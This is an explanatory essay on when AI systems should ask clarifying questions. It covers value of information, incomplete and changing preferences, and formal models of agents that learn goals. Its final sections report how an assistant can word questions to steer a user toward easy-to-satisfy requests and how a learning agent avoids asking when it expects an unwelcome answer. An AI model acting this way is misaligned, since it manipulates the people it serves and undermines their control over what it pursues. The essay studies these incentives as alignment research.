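# The Limits of Clarifying Questions as a Remedy for Misaligned AI

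## What clarifying questions are meant to fix

A clarifying question is one that an AI system asks the person it works for, before or during a task, to find out what that person wants. Such questions are a common proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Instructions leave things out, and a capable system that fills in the missing details badly can do damage while following the instructions exactly. Clarifying questions are an obvious remedy if the problem is missing information.

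When someone tells an AI system, "Book me the best flight," that person is its principal, the person or group it acts for and whose instructions it follows. A system can have several principals at once. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

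The "best" flight might be the cheapest or the fastest. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the principal would accept a departure at five in the morning, an airport ninety minutes from the city, or a cheap nonrefundable fare. The principal would have a preference in many of these cases if they came up. The specification gap is the difference between what an instruction specifies and what the principal would want done in every case it covers.

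Longer instructions narrow the gap between what people ask for and what they want, but complete ones would be impractically long. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to Borges's story of cartographers whose perfectly accurate map grows as large as the empire it depicts. A request for a picture that specified every shadow and texture would be about as long as a list of the picture's pixels. On this view, people are right to leave out most details, as long as they include the ones that matter.

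An AI can recover what the principal left out by asking. This is a form of preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone prefers by asking them or offering them choices. For example, the AI could ask "Do you care more about price or travel time?" or show the principal three itineraries and see which one they pick. It could instead guess from the principal's past bookings or from what most travellers choose. Guessing takes no effort from the principal and is often right, so anyone who argues for asking has to show that it works better than guessing.

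### The value of a question

Decision theory makes that comparison through the value of information: the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of before it, less the cost of asking. In symbols,

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\big] - \max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c$$

where U(a) is the worth of action a to the principal, o is the answer, and c is the cost of asking. The first term is the expected worth of the best action once the answer is in. The second is the expected worth of the best action now. Pranav M R and colleagues use the same expression without c, and account for the user's patience by limiting how many questions the assistant may ask.

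Suppose a user asks an assistant to book the "best" flight, and the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to "best" meaning cheapest and 0.4 to it meaning fastest. The right flight is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the time and annoyance it causes. Booking the cheapest flight without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and booking the fastest is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. An assistant that asks first will book the right flight either way, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9, or 3 more than the better of the two guesses.

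Whether the assistant should ask depends on the numbers. If the likelier meaning has probability p, the gain from asking is 10(1 − p) − 1, which is zero at p = 0.9, so an assistant that is more than 90% sure should book without asking. If a wrong booking is worth −20, booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and asking first gains 11. Asking helps only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If a single flight is both cheapest and fastest, the assistant should book it however unsure it is about the principal's preference, and asking loses 1.

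Some clarifying questions are more useful than others. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. But the assistant seldom knows beforehand which missing detail matters most to the user, so it still has to predict which question to ask. If it predicts badly, it tries the user's patience with trivial questions.

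### From calendar software to language models

The idea is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) lists twelve principles for software in which either the user or the program can take the next step. One is that designers should account for uncertainty about the user's goals. Another is that the program should use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, while weighing the risk of bothering the user needlessly.

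Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program at Microsoft Research that examined a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility at the estimated probability.

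This gives two thresholds. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth the reverse. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it interrupts the user but never does the wrong thing. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. An unwanted action is worse for a user deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz also allowed LookOut to do less when unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

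LookOut's question was easy to answer, though. Someone who has just read an email about a meeting knows whether they want it in their calendar, and a yes or no is a complete answer.

Work on decision-theoretic elicitation addressed a harder unknown, the user's whole utility function. Pranav M R and colleagues describe how researchers in this area treat elicitation as a sequence of decisions, in which each query imposes some burden and each answer may improve later choices. A question can then be worth asking because its answer helps determine what to ask next. For example, the answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not identify a flight, but the assistant can use it to decide whether to ask about refunds. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask questions along these lines, and it helped the people who used it.

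Guessing has also improved, because language models have learned a lot about what people tend to want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models the choice between asking and guessing. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite patterns, such as budget travellers and luxury travellers. Each preference departs from the group's pattern with probability p, as when a budget traveller splurges on one dinner. The system knows how common each group is but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses.

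Because preferences come in bundles, an answer about hotels also helps predict preferences about restaurants. With two equally large groups and ten preferences, guessing gets five right on average. Asking one question improves on that as long as p is below one third. Above that rate, the answer reveals too little about the other nine preferences to justify asking.

Lopsided groups change the advice. Let nine users in ten share one pattern, with three preferences each and no exceptions. Guessing the majority pattern is worth 2.7 on average and asking one question is worth 2, so a system that maximises the average never asks. The tenth user gets every detail wrong, every time. Park and colleagues draw the general conclusion that minorities lose out when the system guesses, and they examine what happens when a designer gives extra weight to the users who fare worst. On data from 5,000 people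 who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, with a cost of 0.3 per question, four questions gave the best average result. A stronger aversion to inequality raised the best number to nine, and then to all ten. (The relation is not always so tidy: in the theoretical model the best number of questions can rise with aversion to inequality and then fall again.)

The model assumes that users know their own preferences and that every answer they give is true. Park and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a visitor to an unfamiliar city may not know which type of tourist she is. They get around this by asking about specifics, such as which of two named places she would rather see, and inferring her type from her answers.

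### Asking as a safeguard

Writing on AI alignment also treats clarifying questions as a way to make powerful systems safer. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* considers an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, that carries out limited orders instead of pursuing long-range goals of its own. One reason to think such a system would be easier to make safe is that it can query its user before and during a task, provided it recognises that the situation is ambiguous. An assistant that is certain "best" means cheapest will calculate no benefit from asking, and will book the wrong flight if the user meant something else. Arbital also lists deciding what to ask first and avoiding manipulation as standard difficulties with querying a user.

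Participants in the discussion below the article debate whether a powerful system needs to ask questions at all. One argues that asking a human about every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and that the system could mostly predict the answers. Another replies that predicting human judgement in general is probably much harder than building a system that avoids needless side effects and reports the large ones for checking. Both want to avoid constant questions, but they disagree about how far prediction can replace the few that remain.

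Developers now advise their models on when to ask clarifying questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the defaults in an early version. OpenAI (2025) later gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask as appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours more guessing by agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They should fill in missing details themselves while keeping tight control of side effects.

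The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't reach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the passage on the dangers at either extreme. A model that follows only the letter of an instruction fails in cases nobody foresaw, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

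The examples in the new document show when OpenAI thinks the model should ask a question. In one that Mowshowitz reproduces, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask about adding a note before it places the order. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports several more. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to finish. If a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question, but it should ask none if the same user is buying cupcakes for a child's class. When a user compares job offers, Infobae reports, the model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, without asking first, provided it shows those assumptions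 and lets the user correct them.

These verdicts fit the value-of-information calculation fairly well. The model asks when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and doesn't ask when the context already supplies the answer. The verdicts are less useful in close cases. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the decision is difficult. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

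### Four assumptions in the calculation

Asking about the flight gained 3 because the answer replaced a 60 per cent guess with certainty. Going from a guess to certainty depends on four assumptions, and the failure of each one limits clarifying questions in a different way.

The calculation assumes that the principal has a settled preference, meaning one that exists before the question is asked and stays the same across equivalent wordings. Someone who has never weighed money against hours may have only a constructed preference, which they form while answering, partly from what the question supplies.

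A clarifying question can reveal what a user prefers only if the answer doesn't depend on the wording. "Would you pay €80 to save three hours?" and "Would you travel three hours longer to save €80?" describe the same pair of flights. A user who chooses a different flight depending on the question is showing a framing effect, a change in answers caused by describing the same options differently. In that case, the answer reflects the assistant's phrasing and doesn't establish which flight the user prefers.

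A clarifying question is meant only to find out the principal's answer. But the choice, wording or order of questions can also steer that answer, whether or not anyone intends it. An assistant that does better when its principal is easily satisfied has a reason to ask in a way that leads to easy requests.

A clarifying question helps only if the principal can answer it. Most people can choose between a cheap flight and a fast one, but fewer can say whether two separate tickets with a tight connection are an acceptable risk. When a principal does not understand the work, their answer may be a poor guide to what they would want if they did.

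Asking can still be better than guessing when the answers are slightly unreliable. If the answer names the flight the principal really wants nine times in ten, asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8, compared with 6 for guessing. At seven times in ten, asking is worth 7 − 1 = 6, which is no better than guessing. This calculation assumes there is a fact about what the principal really wants, against which someone could check the answers. If the question itself produced the preference, there is no such fact and therefore no accuracy rate to use in the calculation.

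## Philosophical arguments that some answers are not settled

Suppose Ana has two job offers and asks an AI assistant to accept whichever one she prefers. Job A is at a bank and pays €60,000 a year. Job B is at a museum and pays €50,000, but the work is more interesting. The assistant asks which job she prefers, and Ana says she has no preference.

She may have a preference without knowing it. Perhaps friends who have heard her talk about work for years could say at once that she wants the museum. More questions can help, especially indirect ones, such as which of her past jobs she misses. Park and colleagues used indirect questions for the tourist who doesn't know what type she is.

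Ana may instead have incomplete preferences, ranking many jobs against each other but not these two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor likes both equally. If so, "no preference" is a true and complete answer, and there is no hidden preference for further questions to uncover.

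Or Ana may have no preference until she decides. If the assistant presses her, she will think it over and sincerely answer "the museum," but she will have formed that preference by deciding. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that people can form new preferences by deliberating, even if they learn nothing new.

In Wang's example, a traveller chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. An assistant that sees only the final choice cannot tell these situations apart. If it concludes that the traveller cares more about low prices than about architecture, it could be badly wrong if the traveller picked arbitrarily.

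### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument shows why "no preference" does not always mean a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a well-known version by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two original careers were not equal.

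Raz's argument is about how good the careers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar argument about preferences back to the 1950s, and this is the version that matters for an assistant. Suppose the bank might add €1,000 to its offer, and call the improved job A+. The assistant asks about each pair, and Ana says that:

- she has no preference between A and B
- she prefers A+ to A
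- she has no preference between A+ and B.

Now suppose the assistant gives each job a utility u and records "no preference" as equal utility. It then has to write:

$$u(A) = u(B), \qquad u(A^+) > u(A), \qquad u(A^+) = u(B)$$

The two equations imply that u(A+) = u(A), which contradicts the inequality, so no set of numbers can fit all three answers. Ana hasn't contradicted herself, though, because she never said the jobs were equal. The assistant introduced the contradiction by translating "no preference" into an equals sign.

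An assistant could avoid the problem by treating one of the answers as noise. But if it keeps the first two answers and drops the last, it will calculate that A+ is better than B. It will then accept the bank job as soon as the bank offers another €1,000, even though Ana has said that this would not decide the matter.

The assumption at fault is completeness, which holds that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The value-of-information formula relies on this assumption because it gives every action a single value, U(a).

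Wang proposes that an assistant represent a gap with several utility functions, or scoring rules, that weigh a person's objectives slightly differently. The assistant records a preference only when the same option scores higher under every rule. Let a job's score be its salary in thousands plus w times its interest, with the bank rated 5 for interest and the museum 8. Suppose Ana finds any w from 2 to 5 reasonable. The bank wins by 70 to 66 at w = 2, but the museum wins by 90 to 85 at w = 5, so the assistant records a gap. An extra €1,000 raises the bank's scores to 71 and 86, which leaves the gap in place. An extra €6,000 raises them to 76 and 91, so the bank beats the museum at every weight Ana finds reasonable and the assistant can accept its offer. Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one rule.

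Gaps can also let an assistant leave Ana worse off through swaps she approves. Suppose it has secured A+ for her. It swaps A+ for B because she has no preference between them, and later swaps B for A for the same reason. She has now lost €1,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to a remedy in recent decision theory, which is never to accept an option that is worse than one already turned down. An assistant that follows this rule must remember which options Ana gave up as well as what she said about them.

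### Other explanations of the same answers

Some philosophers deny that the small-improvement argument reveals a gap. They think that one career is better and that people can't tell which. Wang replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he could have predicted exactly how much he would help the war effort and how much his mother would suffer, intuitively the choice would still have been hard. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student still wouldn't have known how much each of those things mattered.

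Another explanation is vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and counting his hairs wouldn't settle it. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate in this way. John Broome also explains these cases as vagueness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to a principle central to his argument.

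*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) adds a fourth relation, "on a par", to "better", "worse" and "equal". Two options are on a par when they are comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value, but neither is better and they are not equal.

On all of these views, the assistant cannot record both of Ana's "no preference" answers as ties, but the views differ on what it should do next. If Ana is merely ignorant, more information might help her. Chang holds in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin flip is permissible when the problem is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but that if the jobs are on a par, nothing about the jobs themselves could justify one. Wang is less strict, holding that picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona seems fine, while Sartre's student should probably not toss a coin. Wang's distinction is more useful for an assistant, which has to save its questions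 for the choices that matter.

### Choices that change the chooser

Ana at least knows roughly what office work is like, but some choices lead to experiences that a person cannot picture beforehand. L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) illustrates this with an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all say that it's wonderful, but that you have to become one to understand. Her real-life example is having a first child.

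Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which they could learn only by having it, and also changes their core preferences. Becoming a parent is transformative in this sense, so someone deciding whether to do it can't choose by comparing life as a parent with life without children. Answering a clarifying question such as "Would you be happier with a child?" requires that comparison.

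Changing preferences are a separate difficulty. Bykvist asks whether a person deciding about parenthood should consult their current, career-driven self or the family-oriented person they expect to become, but an assistant can question only the current self.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. Someone who looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like, and someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a sensible guess about how a yellow one tastes. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate how desirable a new experience would be. Paul answers the sibling example by saying that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. This protects her definition but means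 fewer people face the problem.

Even if Ana could foresee every day of life as a parent, she might still rank that life low by her present preferences and high by her later ones. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, Paul's preferred solution is to reconfigure the decision, so that Ana asks herself whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. She can answer this now, so an assistant could usefully ask it, but the assistant won't know from her answer whether she will be glad of the choice in ten years.

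### Preferences as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use incomplete and changing preferences to criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. On this approach, an AI system is aligned with its principal if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. They object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. The paper models this construction in three steps. Ana would evaluate the jobs separately for pay, interest and so on, then trade off these evaluations as far as she can, and then decide.

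An assistant that learns only what a person chose will have trouble applying that choice to new cases. Suppose Ana chooses the museum, and then another bank offers her fascinating work. She may want the new job if she chose the museum because the work was interesting, but she won't if she chose it because she disapproves of banks. Asking her why she chose the museum is therefore better than asking her to rank another twenty jobs. The criticism applies more to questions that collect only rankings than to questions in general.

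This is a stronger objection to a system that completes the ranking itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a system could reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference between them. For example, it might influence people towards particular careers because it is programmed to treat those careers as best.

The paper also concedes that in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning travel or doing maths homework, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a single score can represent what they want. The flight booking is one of these cases. For assistants that help someone across many parts of life, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards for what a good assistant does. Wang objects that those standards can also conflict, with no correct way to trade one off against another. A good assistant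 should presumably be both frank and unintrusive, and Ana's job choice might call for more of one or the other.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and claim that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in forming it. They model a person's preferences as a state that changes over time, along with the person's beliefs and the world. For the preferences alone, the model gives a probability

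$$\Pr(\theta' \mid \theta, m, a, b, x)$$

that someone whose preferences are now θ will have preferences θ′ at the next step. Here m is the structure of the interaction, which includes how the AI frames options and asks for input. The other terms are the AI's action a, the person's beliefs b and the state of the world x. In the value-of-information calculation, an answer changes the assistant's beliefs about U, and U itself stays the same. In this model, tomorrow's preferences θ′ can depend on today's question m.

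Kanwal and Tran base the claim mainly on psychological evidence that answers vary with wording and order. They also report that making a choice changes later preferences most often when the original preferences were weak or uncertain, which suggests that their general claim applies mainly to such preferences. The assistant's wording might well affect which job Ana comes to want, but someone with a severe peanut allergy will still want to avoid peanuts however the assistant words the question.

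Kanwal and Tran propose a safeguard that limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. The safeguard is hard to apply to a preference that doesn't exist yet. If Ana would have had no preference without the question, it is unclear how far she has moved when she chooses the museum. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits open. They also say that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in preference count as improvements.

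### What a better-informed principal would want

One reply is that the assistant should aim to satisfy Ana's idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and had thought harder. Her answers are then imperfect evidence of those preferences, and the assistant can improve them by informing her before it asks. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research, in which students' preferences about education rested on mistaken folk theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories. If the museum is about to lose its funding, telling Ana so may settle her choice.

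Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when people are mistaken about the facts or still learning what they like, but it won't necessarily close a gap. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that some comparisons are imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Parfit was right, a perfectly informed Ana might still say she has no preference. Philosophers who think hard choices are hard only because we lack information will expect her to have one, but an assistant may have no way to find out what it is.

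Idealisation also has a problem when preferences change for reasons other than learning. A person may be equally well informed before and after becoming a parent and still want different things. Kanwal and Tran propose a test that relies on the later view, in which the person judges the whole course of events from where they end up. But the change itself may produce the later approval. In Paul's story, every vampire is happy to be a vampire, and Paul raises the possibility that the bite itself distorted their desires.

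### Answering as deciding

The other reply is that Ana has no preference to report, but this doesn't matter because she is entitled to decide. Someone who tells a decorator to paint the kitchen blue gives a good instruction, even if they had no opinion about the colour a minute earlier. Their answer creates the missing part of the specification, and the decorator can start work.

Ruth Chang thinks that people facing options on a par either commit or drift, according to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's report on a talk Chang gave in February 2025. To commit is to put oneself behind an option, which in her view makes that option more valuable. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she gives the example of someone choosing between law and philosophy. Committing to philosophy gives that person a new reason to be a philosopher.

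This defends clarifying questions as a way of getting instructions, but not as a way of discovering what someone already wanted. The difference affects when an assistant should ask. In the flight example, an assistant that was more than 90% sure of the answer did better to book without asking. But if the person has yet to decide, a confident prediction can't replace their decision. Cheng reports Chang's view that a machine may predict how someone would commit, but human and machine values will diverge without the actual commitment. So the assistant has a reason to ask Ana about the jobs even if it is 95% sure that she will say "the museum".

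A good question also has to meet a different standard when Ana's answer creates her preference. If she already had one, a leading question would produce an error that later evidence might expose, but here the wording shapes what she wants. The assistant therefore has to earn trust through the way it asks, by describing both jobs fairly, letting her postpone the decision, and telling her which offers she can't get back once she has declined them.

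Ana might also say "the museum, I suppose" just to end the conversation, which is closer to drifting than committing. Her answer still permits the assistant to accept the museum's offer, but it is poor evidence about her values, and the assistant shouldn't use it to choose her next job.

Decisions also take time, and each one may close only a small part of the specification gap. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and defeat its own purpose. The reply works best for choices like Ana's, which are rare and slow.

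Chang thinks current AI systems are poorly suited to leaving such choices to people. She tells Cherwell that models force a ranking where none exists, and that fixing this requires fundamentally rewiring their architecture. Wang shares the worry about systems that optimise a score, but complains that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means and neglects advanced language models. A language model can already describe a choice as hard and set out both sides. Wang doubts that it can reliably predict which choices people find hard in this sense, because data on human choices rarely distinguish a missing ranking from a tie or from uncertainty.

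### How common such cases are

A convincing example shows that a preference can be incomplete, but not how often an assistant will encounter incomplete preferences. Philosophers disagree widely on a closely related question, how often options are incomparable, meaning that no ranking of any kind holds between them. Chang (2013) reports in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that some philosophers find incomparability everywhere, from choosing a hairstyle to choosing a career. Others, along with most economists and decision theorists, think it is rare or doesn't exist.

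Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two empirical papers, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. That evidence makes it harder to dismiss the philosophical examples as inventions, but it doesn't show how often preferences are incomplete in the tasks people delegate to AI. The examples are a biased sample, because philosophers picked careers, children and wartime loyalties for their difficulty, and most errands are more like buying groceries.

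To estimate how common these gaps are, researchers could take choices that people actually delegate, improve one option slightly, and count how often people still prefer neither option. They would also have to separate people with a gap in their preferences from people who are unsure what they prefer. Letting respondents answer "I can't compare these" may not be enough because, as Wang notes, this works only if they can reliably tell the difference themselves.

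## Formal models of an agent that learns its goal by asking

So far, Ana's assistant has had no stake in which job she prefers. Suppose instead that its developer scores it on how often it gets her what she asks for. The bank is keen to hire her, so the assistant has a 95% chance of securing that job. The museum wants a portfolio and a second interview, so the chance there is only 50%. The assistant will score better if she says "the bank", and it chooses how to word the question.

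Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, describes this as the default for an artificial general intelligence whose goals involve dealing with people. Such a system has a reason to influence its users as a means to its goals, and if it follows instructions, it will predict more success when the instructions are easier. In *User maximization* (2016), a companion entry, Yudkowsky traces the incentive to the place of the user's instructions in the formula that the system maximises. If the instruction I is a constant, the system can only choose the action a that is most likely to succeed:

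$$\max_{a} P(\text{success}\mid a, I)$$

If the instruction depends on a question q, and the system also chooses the question, it solves a different problem:

$$\max_{q}\sum_{I}P(I\mid q)\,\max_{a}P(\text{success}\mid a,I)$$

If a neutral question gets "the bank" from Ana half the time, the assistant succeeds 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of the time. If a question that dwells on salary gets "the bank" 80% of the time, the success rate rises to 86%. The formula doesn't penalize the salary question, even if the question moves Ana away from the job she would have liked better.

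Yudkowsky states a principle without a worked model. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) made the related point that an agent that learns values from what it observes is selecting the values it will come to have. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) then supplied definitions, theorems and small simulations for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. The paper mentions an algorithm that earns reward when a user correctly types in a secret password, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

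### The child who asks a parent

In the main example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent. A reward function assigns a number to each way things could turn out. The banker function R_B is easy to satisfy and always gives 10, while the doctor function R_D always gives 1. The child asks the mother (M) or the father (F), hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), and adopts the career named. The possible histories are therefore MB, MD, FB and FD.

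A learning process, written ρ, gives the probability of each reward function after each history. Here R_B has probability 1 after MB or FB, and R_D has probability 1 after MD or FD. The child chooses a policy π, which is a rule for acting, to maximise

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

where ξ is the prior, the child's initial probabilities for what each parent would say. The history h appears twice in the inner sum. R(h) is how well the child does by a given reward function, and P(R | h, ρ) is the chance that this function is the one that counts. So an agent can raise V by doing better at its goal, or by ending up with a goal that pays more.

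Whether the child can exploit this depends on the prior. Suppose the child knows that the parents agree, and gives "both say banker" and "both say doctor" a probability of one half each. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was there all along. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Let μ be an environment, which here is a full description of what each parent would answer. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every history

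$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The child's actions can then help to find out which environment is the real one, but they can't change which goal goes with it.

Now suppose the child thinks the parents answer independently, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. Each parent is equally likely to say either thing, so the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. This process is unriggable. Formally, let e_ρ(h) be the average reward function after history h, with each R weighted by P(R | h, ρ). The process is unriggable if the expected value

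$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Here it is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks.

The child can still affect the result in particular cases, so the process is not uninfluenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to assign banking with certainty to match what the child learns from the mother, and medicine with certainty to match what the child learns from the father, which is impossible.

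Finally, suppose the child is sure that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother produces R_B, worth 10, and asking the father produces R_D, worth 1. The child can therefore pick a career by choosing which parent to ask, much as Ana's assistant picks a job by choosing which question to ask. The expected reward function now depends on the policy, which makes the process riggable.

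Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin flip, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

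Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments gives the same average reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour. But the matching process can include peculiar goals. When the parents answer independently and both would say "banker", one of these goals is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which neither parent would have recommended.

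### Giving up reward for certain

Suppose now that asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either reward function. A child who is sure that she would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor" will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking her is worse under both reward functions, since a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy is sure to do better according to every reward function the child might learn.

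An agent that maximises V with an unriggable process never does this. For riggable processes, Armstrong and colleagues prove an exact link. A learning process is riggable if and only if there is some relabelling of its reward functions under which the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the process alone. (It also has to preserve weighted averages.)

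The proof constructs the relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and a′, lead to different reward functions on average. The relabelling makes every reward function rate a′ exactly 1 point above a. It also makes the average function after a give 1 to a and 2 to a′, and the average function after a′ give −1 to a and 0 to a′. The agent therefore expects 1 from choosing a and 0 from choosing a′, so it chooses a even though every reward function rates a lower.

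Not every agent with a riggable process sacrifices reward. Without the 1-point penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But a designer who uses a riggable process relies on the particular rewards being harmless, because the process gives no protection.

### Pointless, avoided and misdirected questions

Armstrong and colleagues also ran simulations on a 4 × 3 grid. Money one square north of the start is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its career. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two careers equal probability. The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action through trial and error, and repeated each setup 1,000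 times.

They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, for which the correct career is always the one the mother would name. They also used the mother's answer to work out the true value of what each agent did.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
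| Both "doctor", known in advance | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", asking her is pointless. But its reward function becomes R_B only if it has asked her, so it walks to her and back before taking the money. This takes five moves instead of one.

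When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking. Until it asks, half of its reward function is still R_B, so it credits itself with half of the 10 points for the money. Asking would leave it with R_D and a reward below 1. This failure matters more for clarifying questions than the others in the table, because an assistant that expects an unwelcome answer has the same reason to leave an instruction ambiguous.

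When all four combinations are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Depending on his answer, it gets a reward of 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and then the agent's true reward is −0.3. Overall, its true reward averages 2.45.

These true values depend on a stipulation that the mother is the right person to ask, since nothing in the grid makes her a better judge of careers. The results show what happens when an agent's learning rule departs from the standard its designer had in mind, which the designer still has to supply.

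### Asking what the answer would have been

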